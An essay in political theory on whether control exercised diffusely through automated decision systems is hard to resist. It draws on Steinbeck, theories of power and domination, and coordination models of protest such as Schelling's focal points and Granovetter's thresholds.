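# Diffuse control through AI systems and the problem of having no ruler to resist

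## The claim that control without a ruler is hard to resist

Diffuse control is control over people's options or conduct that results from many systems and institutions together, with no single person or body directing the whole. Markets and bureaucracies are older sources of it, and automated decision systems are a newer one. These systems include any software, from a simple formula to a modern AI model, that makes or largely determines decisions about people. The worry is that people will find diffuse control unusually hard to resist, because resistance has usually needed somebody to oppose. The American Declaration of Independence, for example, lists complaints against one king, and the colonists could not have written it that way if they had had the same complaints but no king. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) quotes the first complaint, "He has refused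 his Assent to Laws".

John Steinbeck dramatized this difficulty in *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), his novel about farming families who lose their land in the Depression. A man on a tractor has come to knock down a tenant farmer's house, and the tenant threatens to shoot him. The driver says he is the wrong man to shoot, because another driver would take his place long before the tenant was hanged for the killing. He says his orders came from the bank, so the tenant proposes taking his rifle to the bank's president and board of directors. But the driver has heard that the bank gets its own orders from the East, and that those orders were to make the land show a profit or close. When the tenant asks, "Who can we shoot?", the driver says he doesn't know and that maybe there is nobody.

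*Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2008), a dialogue between two theorists of power, ends its quotation from Steinbeck before the tenant's answer. The tenant says that, unlike lightning or an earthquake, this bad thing was made by men and so can be changed. Steinbeck's scene therefore includes both the claim and a reply to it, though the reply doesn't help the tenant when the tractor then crushes the corner of his house.

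Suppose a woman in an American city applies for warehouse jobs in 2026. Software ranks the applicants before any manager reads their applications. A screening company scores her for a landlord who uses a pricing program to set the rent. The state's eligibility software cuts off her food aid. A ranking algorithm picks the news she sees on her phone, which may not include anything about the other systems. These systems have different owners and suppliers, and nobody decided that together they should make her life harder.

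Each part of the woman's situation is ordinary. *Inescapable AI* (2024), written by Kevin De Liban for TechTonic Justice, an organisation that supports legal aid to low-income Americans, estimates that at least 24.4 million low-wage workers face AI-related decisions in hiring or management. The figure for landlords' background screening is 39.8 million low-income people, for food aid 42 million, and for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, 73 million. The report concludes that essentially all 92 million low-income people in the United States have some basic part of their lives decided by AI. These figures use a deliberately broad definition of AI and count everyone exposed to it, including people whose applications went through eligibility software without a problem. They make the woman's situation plausible but don't measure how many people share it.

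### From a harm to an effective protest

The claim is easier to test as a chain of five steps.

1. People notice a harm.
2. They hold someone responsible for it.
3. They learn that others share the grievance.
4. They act on the same target.
5. Their action costs the target something.

The opening steps, naming and blaming, come from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) follows them with claiming, which means asking whoever is responsible for a remedy. Its example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. The men had long taken it for granted that ten years of the work would leave them short of breath. Only when they stopped taking this for granted did asbestosis become a disease they could claim for, and this was the naming step. A sick man reached the blaming step when he held his employer or the manufacturer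 responsible.

A grievance here means a harm that the people who suffer it consider unjust and possible to put right. Felstiner and colleagues defined it more narrowly, as existing only once a person attributes the injury to the fault of another individual or "social entity". This excludes complaints against no one in particular, such as those about the weather or perhaps inflation. Their wording suits the study of lawsuits, but here it would make the claim true by definition, because control without a culprit could never produce a grievance. Under the broader definition, the tenant has a grievance even though he cannot say against whom, and whether he can do anything about it is an empirical question.

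Diffuse control could block any of the steps that lead to resistance. It can stop people noticing the control, since a job applicant who hears nothing back cannot tell whether a screening program rejected them or there were too many applicants. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) adds that decisions that look trivial individually can be destructive in aggregate, and no single decision gives anyone a reason to pay attention. Adam Clair's Real Life essay *Rule by Nobody*, named after Hannah Arendt's phrase for bureaucracy, describes people left to work out "what it is that even happened to us".

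Blame can be hard to assign because nobody fits it or because too many parties do. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn of "responsibility gaps", harmful actions by AI agents for which nobody can be held to account. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* analyses law-making procedures in which responsibility for a bill spreads when every party could have stopped it and none did. The woman whose food aid stopped might reasonably blame the software supplier, the agency, the legislature that cut the agency's staff, or a clerk who could have overridden the result, and each of them can blame the others.

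Automated control can also keep people from learning that others share their grievance. Steinbeck's tenants can at least see that their neighbours are as hungry as they are; one of them says that otherwise they would be ashamed to go to meeting. An automated score arrives privately, and two neighbours with the same bad score may never compare them. This isolation is serious because, according to *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), resistance becomes possible when citizens agree that an authority has overstepped. Authoritarian censors seem to work on the same theory. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) cites earlier research that found harsh criticism of a government can stay up while censors disproportionately remove material that might bring people together to act.

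Suppose that twenty people with bad tenant-screening scores do find each other. One is angry at the landlord, another at the screening company, a third at Congress. Without a focal point, a target each expects the others to pick, they divide their efforts. Even if they agree on a target, they still need a way to hurt it. In *The Grapes of Wrath*, the owners' men explain that one man on a tractor can replace twelve or fourteen families, so the tenants can't put pressure on the bank by withholding their labour. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment is that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, which would put whole societies in the tenants' position.

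The chain is a simplification. Felstiner and colleagues stressed that the stages are unstable and that people revise their grievances as they talk to companions, lawyers and opponents, so a broken link can be repaired. For instance, someone may start looking for a culprit only after learning that others were hurt. But strength in one link does not seem to make up for weakness in another. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or govern AI. It found that a strong coalition could not substitute for enforceable law, and that knowing exactly whom to blame was not enough where the institution had no feasible alternative to what it was doing. Attribution mattered most early on, while enforcement mattered more once the protesters had won a ruling or a promise.

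### No ruler, a hidden ruler, a ruler out of reach

"There is nobody to shoot" can describe three different situations, and a person affected may not be able to tell which one they are in.

In one kind of case, nobody directs the outcome. Suppose forty employers in a city each buy a hiring tool that marks down applicants for gaps in their work history. Each employer has its own reasons, and none intends to make a woman who spent three years caring for her mother unemployable everywhere, but that is the result. Hayward and Lukes discuss a similar, older case, the decline of housing in American inner cities as firms and middle-class families left for the suburbs. Searching for a guilty party is wasted effort here, and if one employer drops the tool, thirty-nine still use it. The remedy is a rule that binds all of them, such as a law on what hiring software may count, which a public authority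 has to make.

In other cases, somebody directs all or much of the outcome but stays hidden. The New York police at first denied any institutional relationship with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Investigative reporting later contradicted the denial, as Pi and colleagues recount. New rules do little for people who don't know that anyone is using the system on them. They need disclosure, through journalism, records requests, audits or a court order to produce documents.

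In the remaining situation, everybody knows who is responsible, but the responsible party is out of reach or says that the system did it. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that a company based in the United States falls outside their jurisdiction. When a customer complained that Air Canada's chatbot had given misleading information about fares, the airline answered that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, told a court that it made no hiring decisions and so was not subject to employment discrimination law. Pi and colleagues list the Air Canada case among those that ended in compensation. The court rejected Workday's argument, though the lawsuit was unresolved when they wrote. The complainants in all these disputes needed liability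 rules and someone able to enforce them, and more disclosure would have added little.

Confusing individual failures with failures of the system does harm in either direction. Lukes worries about powerful people who escape responsibility by "blaming the system", and his example is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Senior Pentagon officials said that the constitution made state and local officials the first responders. But a Michigan sheriff ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending supplies and a rescue team. Lukes's test is whether an agent could have acted otherwise, and the sheriff is fair evidence that some officials could. Hayward worries about the reverse mistake, in which critics blame individuals and leave alone the institutions that would push their successors into doing the same.

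The tenant in *The Grapes of Wrath* cannot tell whether anyone is directing his eviction. The orders from the East suggest a hidden director, but the tractor driver's last guess is that maybe the thing isn't men at all. Earlier in the chapter, though, the owners or their spokesmen drove into the dooryards and told the tenants through the car windows that the monster, meaning the bank, was responsible, not them. Steinbeck writes that some of these men worshipped the mathematics that drove them because it gave them "a refuge from thought and from feeling". The tenants could see these men, who had the sheriff and the troops behind them.

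Chan and colleagues describe two ways AI could shift power. It could concentrate power further in a "coding elite" of developers, executives and investors, or it could move power away from humans altogether. The second can happen gradually, as separate groups each find it advantageous to hand a function to a capable system and none considers its own share of the risk large enough to worry about. Chan and colleagues insist that this would result from human decisions and is not inevitable. The members of a coding elite can be identified, so the claim that control without a ruler is hard to resist concerns the second possibility. It also covers cases where people still hold power but those subject to it cannot see who they are. On present evidence, these may be most of the cases.

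### What would count as evidence

The strong form of the claim is that people will not resist a system that has no ruler. One successful protest against such a system would refute it. The weaker form, that resistance will be rarer, slower or badly aimed, is more believable but much harder to test, because it needs a comparison. The best evidence for it would be that people harmed by a tangle of automated systems were less angry, or organised less, than people who suffered the same harm from a named official. Records of people who gave up trying to complain because they could find no one to complain to would also support it. Movements that found or created a target anyway would count against it, as would a finding that people put up with named rulers just as quietly.

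That last possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets. Felstiner and colleagues pointed out, well before algorithms were a concern, that only a small fraction of injuries turn into disputes and that most of the rest drop out early. If a thousand tenants don't complain about a screening score, their silence proves little unless we know how many would have complained about a rude landlord.

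Collections of protests against AI have a different weakness, which is that they can leave out harms with no visible target. Pi and colleagues included a case only if identifiable people had made demands of an identifiable target. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it excluded the harms most relevant to the claim. They observe that harms spread over many actors appear harder to contest. Four of their cases were resolved within a year, including the one over Stanford University's algorithm for distributing COVID-19 vaccine. In all four, the harm was immediate and clearly linked to an institution's decision, but the institution also had an easy alternative, so the clear link doesn't fully explain the resolutions. The collection does show that automation alone doesn't make a decision impossible to challenge.

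Silence is hard to interpret as evidence. People may be resisting in ways that leave few traces, such as gaming or dodging the system. They may also be silent because they don't know they have been harmed. Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population exposed to radiation in which 30 per cent will develop cancer and only 10 per cent know they are sick. Two thirds of the victims don't complain, but not because they are content. Fear can also keep people silent. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) sets out a mathematical model in which people weigh their wish to dissent against the punishment for it. In the model, self-censorship spreads as surveillance or the severity of punishment increases, and a sufficiently draconian policy can always eliminate visible dissent.

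Silence can also mean consent. Many people may prefer a formula to a caseworker who dislikes them. A rough way to separate the explanations is to see how people react when conditions change. If they become angry after a newspaper exposes a scoring system, they had been quiet because they didn't know about it. If they become angry after penalties are eased, they had been quiet out of fear. If neither change provokes a reaction, consent is the more likely explanation. Lukes would still hesitate to conclude this, because he holds that power can also shape what people want and believe, against their own interests. Detecting that requires judging what they would have thought without the influence, which nobody can observe directly.

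## Whether people can be dominated when nobody is in charge

When forty employers' hiring tools mark a woman down for a gap in her work history, she may be under somebody's power or may only be unlucky. The difference affects what she can demand and from whom. Domination means being subject to power that one cannot effectively check. Political theorists disagree about whether domination requires a dominating person or group.

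### Two housing shortages

Hayward and Lukes debate this using the example of older American cities, where poor and Black residents struggle to find decent homes they can afford. Steven Lukes, a sociologist, thinks we look for power largely to assign responsibility, so he asks whether someone, alone or in alliance with others, could have acted otherwise. He does not require that the powerful intended the harm, or even that they acted. A landlord who turns away Black tenants has power over the shortage, and so does a city official who makes routine decisions without ever noticing it. But Lukes does not extend this to a family that moves to the suburbs for lower taxes. Thousands of such moves can ruin a city, and he calls the result structural. A structural constraint is a limit on people's options that nobody decided on and that results from the uncoordinated actions of many people.

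Clarissa Hayward, a political scientist, answers that the moves had this effect only because of rules that people had written. American municipalities control their own land use and can spend their taxes on services for residents only, so a family could escape the city's problems by moving across a municipal boundary. The departing firms and white families took much of the tax base with them just as African Americans were arriving in large numbers from the rural South. Nobody coordinated the departures, but under different rules self-interested families would have had less reason to leave. Hayward wants students of power to examine any constraint that is social in origin, unequal in its effects and possible to remedy, even if no one is at fault.

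Hayward's best evidence is the history of the Federal Housing Administration. From the New Deal until the early 1960s, the agency insured the mortgages on close to a third of new American housing, and less than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. Its officials fit Lukes's description of the powerful. They also guaranteed white families' loans on condition that the families bought in racially exclusive neighbourhoods, which gave them a financial stake in keeping the neighbourhoods that way. Identifiable people made this policy, but it later became a structural constraint. By 2008, Hayward writes, no government agency still discriminated in mortgage lending, but homeowners protecting their property values were still reproducing the pattern of exclusion.

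Lukes replies with another housing shortage, in New Orleans two years after Hurricane Katrina. Rents had nearly doubled. The federal emergency agency was closing its trailer camps, and its spokesman said it was "the individual's responsibility" to find somewhere suitable. The city's housing authority had approved the demolition of 4,000 storm-damaged public housing units, although many former tenants would be unable to afford the mixed-income projects planned to replace them. Specific agencies made these decisions and could have made different ones. Yet politicians of both parties had blamed the system, and Lukes worries that this lets people escape responsibility. President Bush said he was responsible "for the problem, and for the solution", but he never explained what he and his officials had failed to do.

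Lukes and Hayward are closer than they seem. Lukes grants that a politician who did nothing to cause a shortage, but could help to end it, is responsible and therefore powerful. Hayward is interested only in constraints that people could remedy, which implies that somebody is able to remedy them. In most cases both would look at the same legislature or housing authority. They disagree most where the remedy would need many people who have no organisation through which to act.

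The choice of vocabulary can still have consequences, for example in law. By Hayward's account, the US Supreme Court under Earl Warren, chief justice from 1953 to 1969, would order a remedy for discrimination on proof of a pattern of discriminatory effects. Later courts required proof that a public agent had intended to discriminate, so even a large pattern of such effects gets no remedy without that proof.

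### Whether domination needs a dominator

Republican theorists, following a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, think of freedom as having no master. Pettit (2026) gives the most influential modern version in *Domination and Subordination*. In Pettit's account, one agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere, more or less at will, in the choices that matter for living in their society. An employer who could fire a worker for talking about politics dominates her even if he lets her talk, because she speaks only with his permission.

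The agent can be a group, but on Pettit's account it must be aware of its power. He imagines someone walking into a café where the customers are hostile racists. They dominate the newcomer if each knows that the others would back him in ordering the newcomer out. If none knows that the others share his hostility, they could become a dominating group but are not one yet. The forty employers are like the customers in this second case. None of them can shut the woman out of work alone, and they don't know what they are doing together, so on Pettit's account they do not jointly dominate her.

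For any person, some set of other people could always gang up and stop her doing what she wants. Pettit doesn't count that bare possibility as domination, because if it counted, everyone would always be dominated and there would be no point in complaining. Some critics think his account is still too broad. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) argues that if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, then markets put most of the world's population in the position of slaves.

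Other critics think it is too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces their case to nineteenth-century labour republicans, who pointed out that a worker without land or tools has to find a boss. She may be free to refuse any particular boss, and nobody in particular dominates her before she signs a contract, but she already cannot avoid having one. Alex Gourevitch, a political theorist, calls this structural domination. Dorothea Gädeke, a philosopher, makes a similar argument about women who avoid any man who could control them but still live under norms that give them less of a say. Pettit's side answers that structures only make it possible for people to dominate one another. That answer fits a husband whom the law favours better than it fits the worker, who has lost some freedom before any dominator has appeared.

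Jaarte offers a compromise in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*. Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, upstream of a fisherman, Bart. Waste from either plant alone would be harmless, but waste from both would poison the fish. Without consulting each other, each owner threatens to dump waste unless Bart pays $1,000 a month for its disposal. Bart has to pay one of them, although neither could have forced him to pay without the other. Jaarte argues that a secret agreement between Alice and Andy would make them more blameworthy but leave Bart with the same options and the same humiliation. On this account, people who don't coordinate can still dominate someone if their shared pattern of behaviour interferes with that person's basic liberties and the person cannot make enough of them consider his or her interests. The person must also lack similar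 power over them, because without this condition everyone in a complex economy would count as dominating everyone else.

The employers seem to meet these conditions. But Jaarte also requires the public to already have a category for what the group's members do, such as "pollution" or "capital flight". Without one, nothing would distinguish Alice and Andy from the customers who keep their plants in business. Yet it would be odd if the woman was not dominated until someone coined a term for rejecting carers by software. The condition is more convincing as an account of when people can recognise who is dominating them.

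### Impersonal forces, condemned and defended

Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* that the "mute compulsion" of economic relations secures the capitalist's domination over the worker, so employers need direct force only in exceptional cases. The philosopher Søren Mau built a theory on the phrase in *Mute Compulsion* (2023). He argues that violence and ideology act on people directly, whereas economic power acts on the material conditions they need to live. A person who owns nothing but her ability to work looks for a job because she needs to eat, and nobody has to threaten or persuade her.

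Employers are also under compulsion. A firm that pays well above the going wage, or keeps making something unprofitable because its owner thinks it worthwhile, risks losing to its competitors. This is why Marxists speak of domination by a social form, meaning a way of organising work and exchange that people sustain by doing what it requires of them. Replacing a greedy owner with a kind one would leave the compulsion in place. But workers and owners do not suffer equally from it, and a purely impersonal account can overlook who benefits. In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis instead analyses structural domination as a relation between the dominators, the dominated, and the roles and norms that uphold the arrangement. On this account, capitalists as a class have collective power without acting jointly.

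Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, accepted that nobody directs a market and thought this was its great merit. A complex economy must keep adjusting to changes that no one fully understands. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he argued that people can submit either to impersonal market forces or to the equally uncontrollable, and therefore arbitrary, power of other people. A fall in the price of wheat may ruin a farmer, but he doesn't have to flatter anyone, as he might if an official allocated land. Hayek later added, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, that people whom the market disappoints have no just complaint against anyone, because nobody has treated them unjustly. If he was right, the woman with the gap in her work history was unlucky but has no grievance.

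Hayek's argument is strongest against a planner who would assign people to jobs, and much weaker against a law on what hiring software may consider. Such a law would bind all employers equally and leave them free to choose whom to hire, and Hayek defended general rules of that kind. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he also made an exception for some monopolists, such as the owner of the only spring in an oasis, who can coerce everyone who needs water. A company whose software scored nearly every job applicant in a city would be in much the same position.

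A version of Hayek's preference now exists for automated government. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems can reduce domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, summarises their reasons: an algorithm has no will of its own, it leaves officials less room for discretion, and it is free of biases that come from mood, hunger or pride. If a formula decides who gets food aid, for example, an applicant does not have to charm an official. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that a bank's lending algorithm could pass on the will of its creators unless citizens have equal influence over the bank's officials. Hamilton thinks something like this has already happened with social media and advertising, where companies can shape what people see and think at their own discretion and users have little power to hold them to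 account. Discretion then lies with a company, rather than with a clerk whom an applicant could at least meet.

It is also less obvious than it was in 2022 that software cannot dominate people. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He applies this definition to town councils and teams of lifeguards, but an AI agent that plans and carries out a day's work appears to meet it too. To dominate, the system would also need unchecked power over somebody and some awareness of having it. Even if a program did qualify, its victims would gain little, because they can't vote it out or shame it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) records the objection that calling software an agent distracts from human responsibility. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic Domination*, avoid the difficulty by arguing that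 algorithms in ride-hailing and food delivery "facilitate" domination, which allows the dominator to be a company behind the algorithm.

### Responsibility without guilt

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed a way to make demands when nobody is guilty. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car to get to work, then finds a flat but can't pay the three months' rent the landlord wants in advance. She faces homelessness although everyone she has dealt with has followed the law and treated her decently.

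Under what Young calls the liability model, we look back for the agent whose wrongful act caused the harm, and finding that agent tends to clear everyone else. This works when a landlord lies about a vacancy, but in Sandy's case there is no such agent. Young therefore adds a political responsibility shared by everyone who contributes to the processes that produce an injustice. They are not to blame for taking part, but they ought to join others in changing the outcome. Hayward (2006) similarly concludes in *On power and responsibility* that people whose actions helped produce a relation of domination must try to understand and change it, even if no one is morally responsible for creating it.

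People who want a target can then ask who could change the process, rather than who caused it. Young suggests looking at who has power over the process, who benefits from it, who has an interest in changing it, and who already belongs to a group that could act. Students campaigning against sweatshops could reasonably press their own universities, which had never run a clothing factory but did license clothes bearing their names. Pettit reaches a similar position in his 2026 paper. He argues that every plausible injustice supports a complaint to somebody, but that this may be a bystander able to put things right, such as the state. One of his examples is a new technology that makes people's hard-earned skills worthless. He warns that the temptation to turn complaints into indictments can distract from rebuilding institutions.

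The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to Young's book, that purely forward-looking responsibility lets people fail to act year after year without becoming guilty of anything. The political theorist Maeve McKeown answers part of this objection by distinguishing pure structural injustice, which no agent can change, from avoidable structural injustice, which powerful agents could change but don't. In avoidable cases, the powerful bear moral responsibility. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies McKeown's distinction to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. It classes the race for high scores as avoidable, although the race looks like a pure case because no single actor created it and well-intentioned researchers keep it going by following normal practice.

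### Who could have changed the hiring tool

The same question applies to everyone involved with the hiring tool, starting with the company that developed it. If one company supplies all forty employers, its engineers could stop the software penalising gaps everywhere with one update. The company might answer that its customers want the penalty and would go to a competitor. That is a real constraint, but on Lukes's test the company could still have acted otherwise, even if it would have lost some sales. If the forty tools came from forty developers, each would have a much better excuse.

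Each employer could also switch the penalty off, though only for its own vacancies. A recruiter at the firm may be able to override the ranking, but has 2,000 applications to get through in an afternoon and a manager who asks for reasons whenever somebody does. This recruiter is close to what Lukes calls powerless, someone who merely transmits what the structure determines. It would be unfair to target the recruiter just because the woman can find their name.

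A rule for all forty employers would have to come from a regulator, or from a legislature if the regulator lacks the authority. Legislators have their own excuse. In Jaarte's main example, investors signal, without coordinating, that they will move their money abroad if a new government carries out its programme, and the government retreats. A legislature that wants AI companies to stay could face the same pressure, but it would still be making a choice under that constraint.

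*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) tries to make such judgments computable for systems of AI agents. For each harmful event, it gives every party in the chain a weight between 0 and 1, based on how much the party contributed to the harm and how far it could reasonably have foreseen it. If the individual weights add up to less than 1, institutions get the rest. For example, if the developer's share were 0.5 and the employers' shares totaled 0.3, institutions would get 0.2. Responsibility never disappears under this scheme, but only because the remainder is assigned to institutions by definition, which doesn't show that they could have prevented the harm. Young would also have objected to dividing responsibility this way, since she thought people share political responsibility without each holding a separate portion.

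*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a harder case, in which an AI agent may keep operating after its owner has died, or its controllers may hide behind shell companies or a decentralised network. The paper suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself, or some entity associated with it, accountable. Even here, some people may be able to intervene, such as whoever runs the computers that the agent uses. Present technology comes nearest to Steinbeck's "nobody to shoot" if those operators are scattered across many countries, because there might then be no single person who could stop the agent.

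Hiring software in an American city is very different from that. Someone could change the outcome, so the woman's problem is mainly finding out who, and courts, journalists and regulators know how to do that. Hayward is right that this may not be enough. Even if the woman had the names of all forty employers, she would still need to give the developer, if they share one, or a legislature a reason to act.

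## How a shared target lets people act together

A complaint from one rejected applicant gives a software developer or a legislature little reason to change anything. Ten thousand complaints might lead to a change if they reach the same office at about the same time. But applicants who have never met can't get together to choose that office, so each has to guess where and when the others will complain.

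### Meeting without an appointment

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) showed that people are surprisingly good at guessing what others will do. He asked students how they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't agree on a time or place beforehand. Many gave the same answer, noon at the clock in Grand Central Station, as the American Economic Association recounts. The clock is their focal point, and a person, a date or an event can also serve as one. People go there because they expect the stranger to expect them there, even if the place isn't convenient for anyone.

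A focal point also has to be the only one of its kind. Schelling gave people maps and asked where they would go to find a partner they couldn't communicate with. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, they went to the crossroads, and when it had one house and many crossroads, most went to the house. On one map of the second kind, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. A woman whom forty employers' software has marked down has forty possible targets, and none stands out as the one that others in her position would also choose.

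Extra information can spoil a focal point. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax bill without talking. Most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to their incomes. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most people went back to halving the bill, because income no longer stood out. If the same thing happens in politics, a careful investigation that names eleven responsible parties could leave people less able to agree on a target than a crude one that names a single culprit. Small puzzles with a few dozen players are weak evidence about politics, but they give some reason to doubt that exposing those responsible is enough to bring people together.

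Schelling applied the idea to mobs. The members of a potential mob need to know where to gather and when to act, since anyone who acts alone is in danger. A leader could tell them, but the authorities can find and remove him. An incident can serve as what Schelling called "a substitute for overt leadership and communication". He added that crowds may find it hard to form spontaneously in a city with no obvious central point. Haddock and Polsby, in *Understanding Riots*, call such an event a "Schelling incident". They point out that throwing the first stone seems less risky to someone who thinks the rest of the crowd is hoping for it.

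Suppose a governor announces that the tax on bread will double on the first of the month. People can gather at his palace that day to oppose him and demand that he withdraw the tax, which he could do in an afternoon. A symbol or an outrage can serve much the same purpose. People may gather at a statue of the governor, or on the street where his police killed somebody, with little doubt about whom to oppose. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) cites the East Germans who protested on their state's fortieth anniversary and the Sandinistas, the Nicaraguan rebels who stormed the National Palace. Hiring software offers no such occasion, because it rejects one applicant on a Tuesday and her neighbour three weeks later.

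### A hundred people and ten targets

Even people who know where to go may stay home until others have gone. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a participation threshold, the number or share of others who must already be acting before that person joins. At the threshold, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. Each person's risk of arrest, for example, falls as the crowd grows.

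Granovetter imagined a hundred people milling around in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 has now seen one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all hundred are rioting. More generally, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

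r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

If 60 per cent have joined, the next round includes everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less. The riot stops growing when F(r), the share of people with a threshold of r or less, equals r, the share who have joined. At that point, everyone whose threshold the crowd has reached is already in it.

Granovetter's crowd has only one riot to join, but his example can be extended to rival targets. Suppose the last digit of each person's threshold determines which of ten targets the same hundred people blame. Those with thresholds 0, 10, 20 and so on blame the landlord, those with thresholds 1, 11, 21 and so on blame the screening company, and the rest blame eight other parties. Each person sees only the protest at their own target. The person with threshold 0 protests outside the landlord's office, but the next most willing person in that group needs to see ten protesters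 and sees only one, so nobody else joins. Nobody protests at the other nine targets, because everyone there needs to see at least one other protester first. Only one person in the hundred acts, even though they are all as angry as before.

More people protest if thresholds are shares of the visible group instead of head counts. The lone protester is then a tenth of the landlord's group, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 10 per cent to join. Two protesters are enough for the person at 20 per cent, and so on until all ten are outside the office, though the other ninety people still do nothing.

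If everyone can see all ten protests and regards them as one cause, each person counts the protesters at every target toward their threshold. The protester at the landlord's office then brings out the person with threshold 1, who goes to the screening company. Those two bring out the person with threshold 2, who goes to a third target, and so on until all hundred are protesting, ten at each target. They still disagree about whom to blame.

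| What people can see | People who act, if thresholds are head counts | People who act, if thresholds are shares of the visible group |
|---|---|---|
| One protest, visible to all | 100 | 100 |
| Only the protest at their own target, with groups sorted by last digit | 1 | 10 |
| Only the protest at their own target, with groups of 0–9, 10–19 and so on | 10 | 10 |
| Ten protests, visible to all as one cause | 100 | 100 |

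Sorting people by last digit suppresses protest especially strongly because it separates the ten people who are readiest to act. If those ten all blame the same party, as in the table's third row, they all turn out, though nobody else does. Having many targets can even help protest a little. Granovetter calculated that if each incident has a 10 per cent chance of setting off a large riot, ten incidents have only a 35 per cent chance of setting off none. He offered this as one possible reason why American cities with larger Black populations had more disorders in the 1960s. Many automated systems will probably produce many scandals, and only one has to set off a large protest. But this advantage depends on each scandal being able to draw on the whole crowd, and in the divided example each can draw on only ten people.

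Granovetter himself was interested in how fragile a single riot is. If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator breaks a window while everyone else looks on. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although ninety-nine of the hundred people are the same. Chance alone can produce this difference. If crowds of a hundred form at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common, slightly more than half of them will produce one rioter or none. The spread of thresholds matters as well as the average. In another of Granovetter's examples, where the average threshold is 25, the number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly a hundred when the standard deviation reaches roughly 12.2.

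Silence does not prove that control is diffuse, because a city may also be quiet under a king whom everybody hates and could name. Someone who sees a lone protester can't tell whether the others are divided among ten targets or whether they share one target but nobody is willing to be the second to protest.

Whether people join in also depends on whom they can see. Granovetter considered a man who would join a riot once half the crowd was rioting. In a crowd of 100 strangers with 48 rioters, he would stay out. But if he knows twenty people in the crowd, fifteen of whom are rioting, and gives friends double weight, he perceives 52.5 per cent of the crowd as rioting and joins. Klein and Marx (2017), in *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* ("If you go, I'll go too!"), found in a simulation that people in less mobile societies underestimate the potential for political change.

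### Knowing that others know

Two people can each know that a rule is unjust and still not act together against it. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe gives the example of two co-workers on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does, and they cannot catch each other's eye through the crowd. Even if both heard the friend, neither can be sure that the other heard, or that the other knows that they heard, so both may stay on the bus. They lack common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

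Chwe argues that public ceremonies create common knowledge because the people attending can see one another attend. He explains some advertising the same way. People want some products, such as a new kind of computer, only if others will have them too. Companies that sell these products will pay a high price to advertise during the Super Bowl because each viewer knows that millions of others are watching. Protesters get the same benefit from a packed square. A thousand private letters of complaint may express as much anger, but the letter writers don't learn about one another.

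Fear makes the problem worse. In the model that Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used to explain why revolutions take people by surprise, people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak. Each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition. Backing a side brings rewards that increase with its public support, and saying what one really thinks is a comfort in itself. Let S be the share of people whom a person expects to back the opposition publicly, and let x, from 0 to 1, be how far that person privately prefers it. They side with the opposition when

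R₁(S) + N(x) > R₀(1 − S) + N(1 − x),

where R₁ and R₀ are the rewards for backing the opposition and the government, and N is the value of staying true to oneself. Someone who detests the government will switch at a low S, and someone who mildly dislikes it will wait. Granovetter took people's thresholds as he found them, so Kuran's inequality supplies a reason for having one.

In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) offers as evidence the many well-informed people who failed to foresee revolutions. In Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin predicted that people his age would die before the revolution came to Russia. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure sixteen months before he fell. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately expected the Shah to survive it. After the communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed, Kuran wrote that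 Eastern Europeans had given governments they despised "an aura of invincibility" by hiding their feelings.

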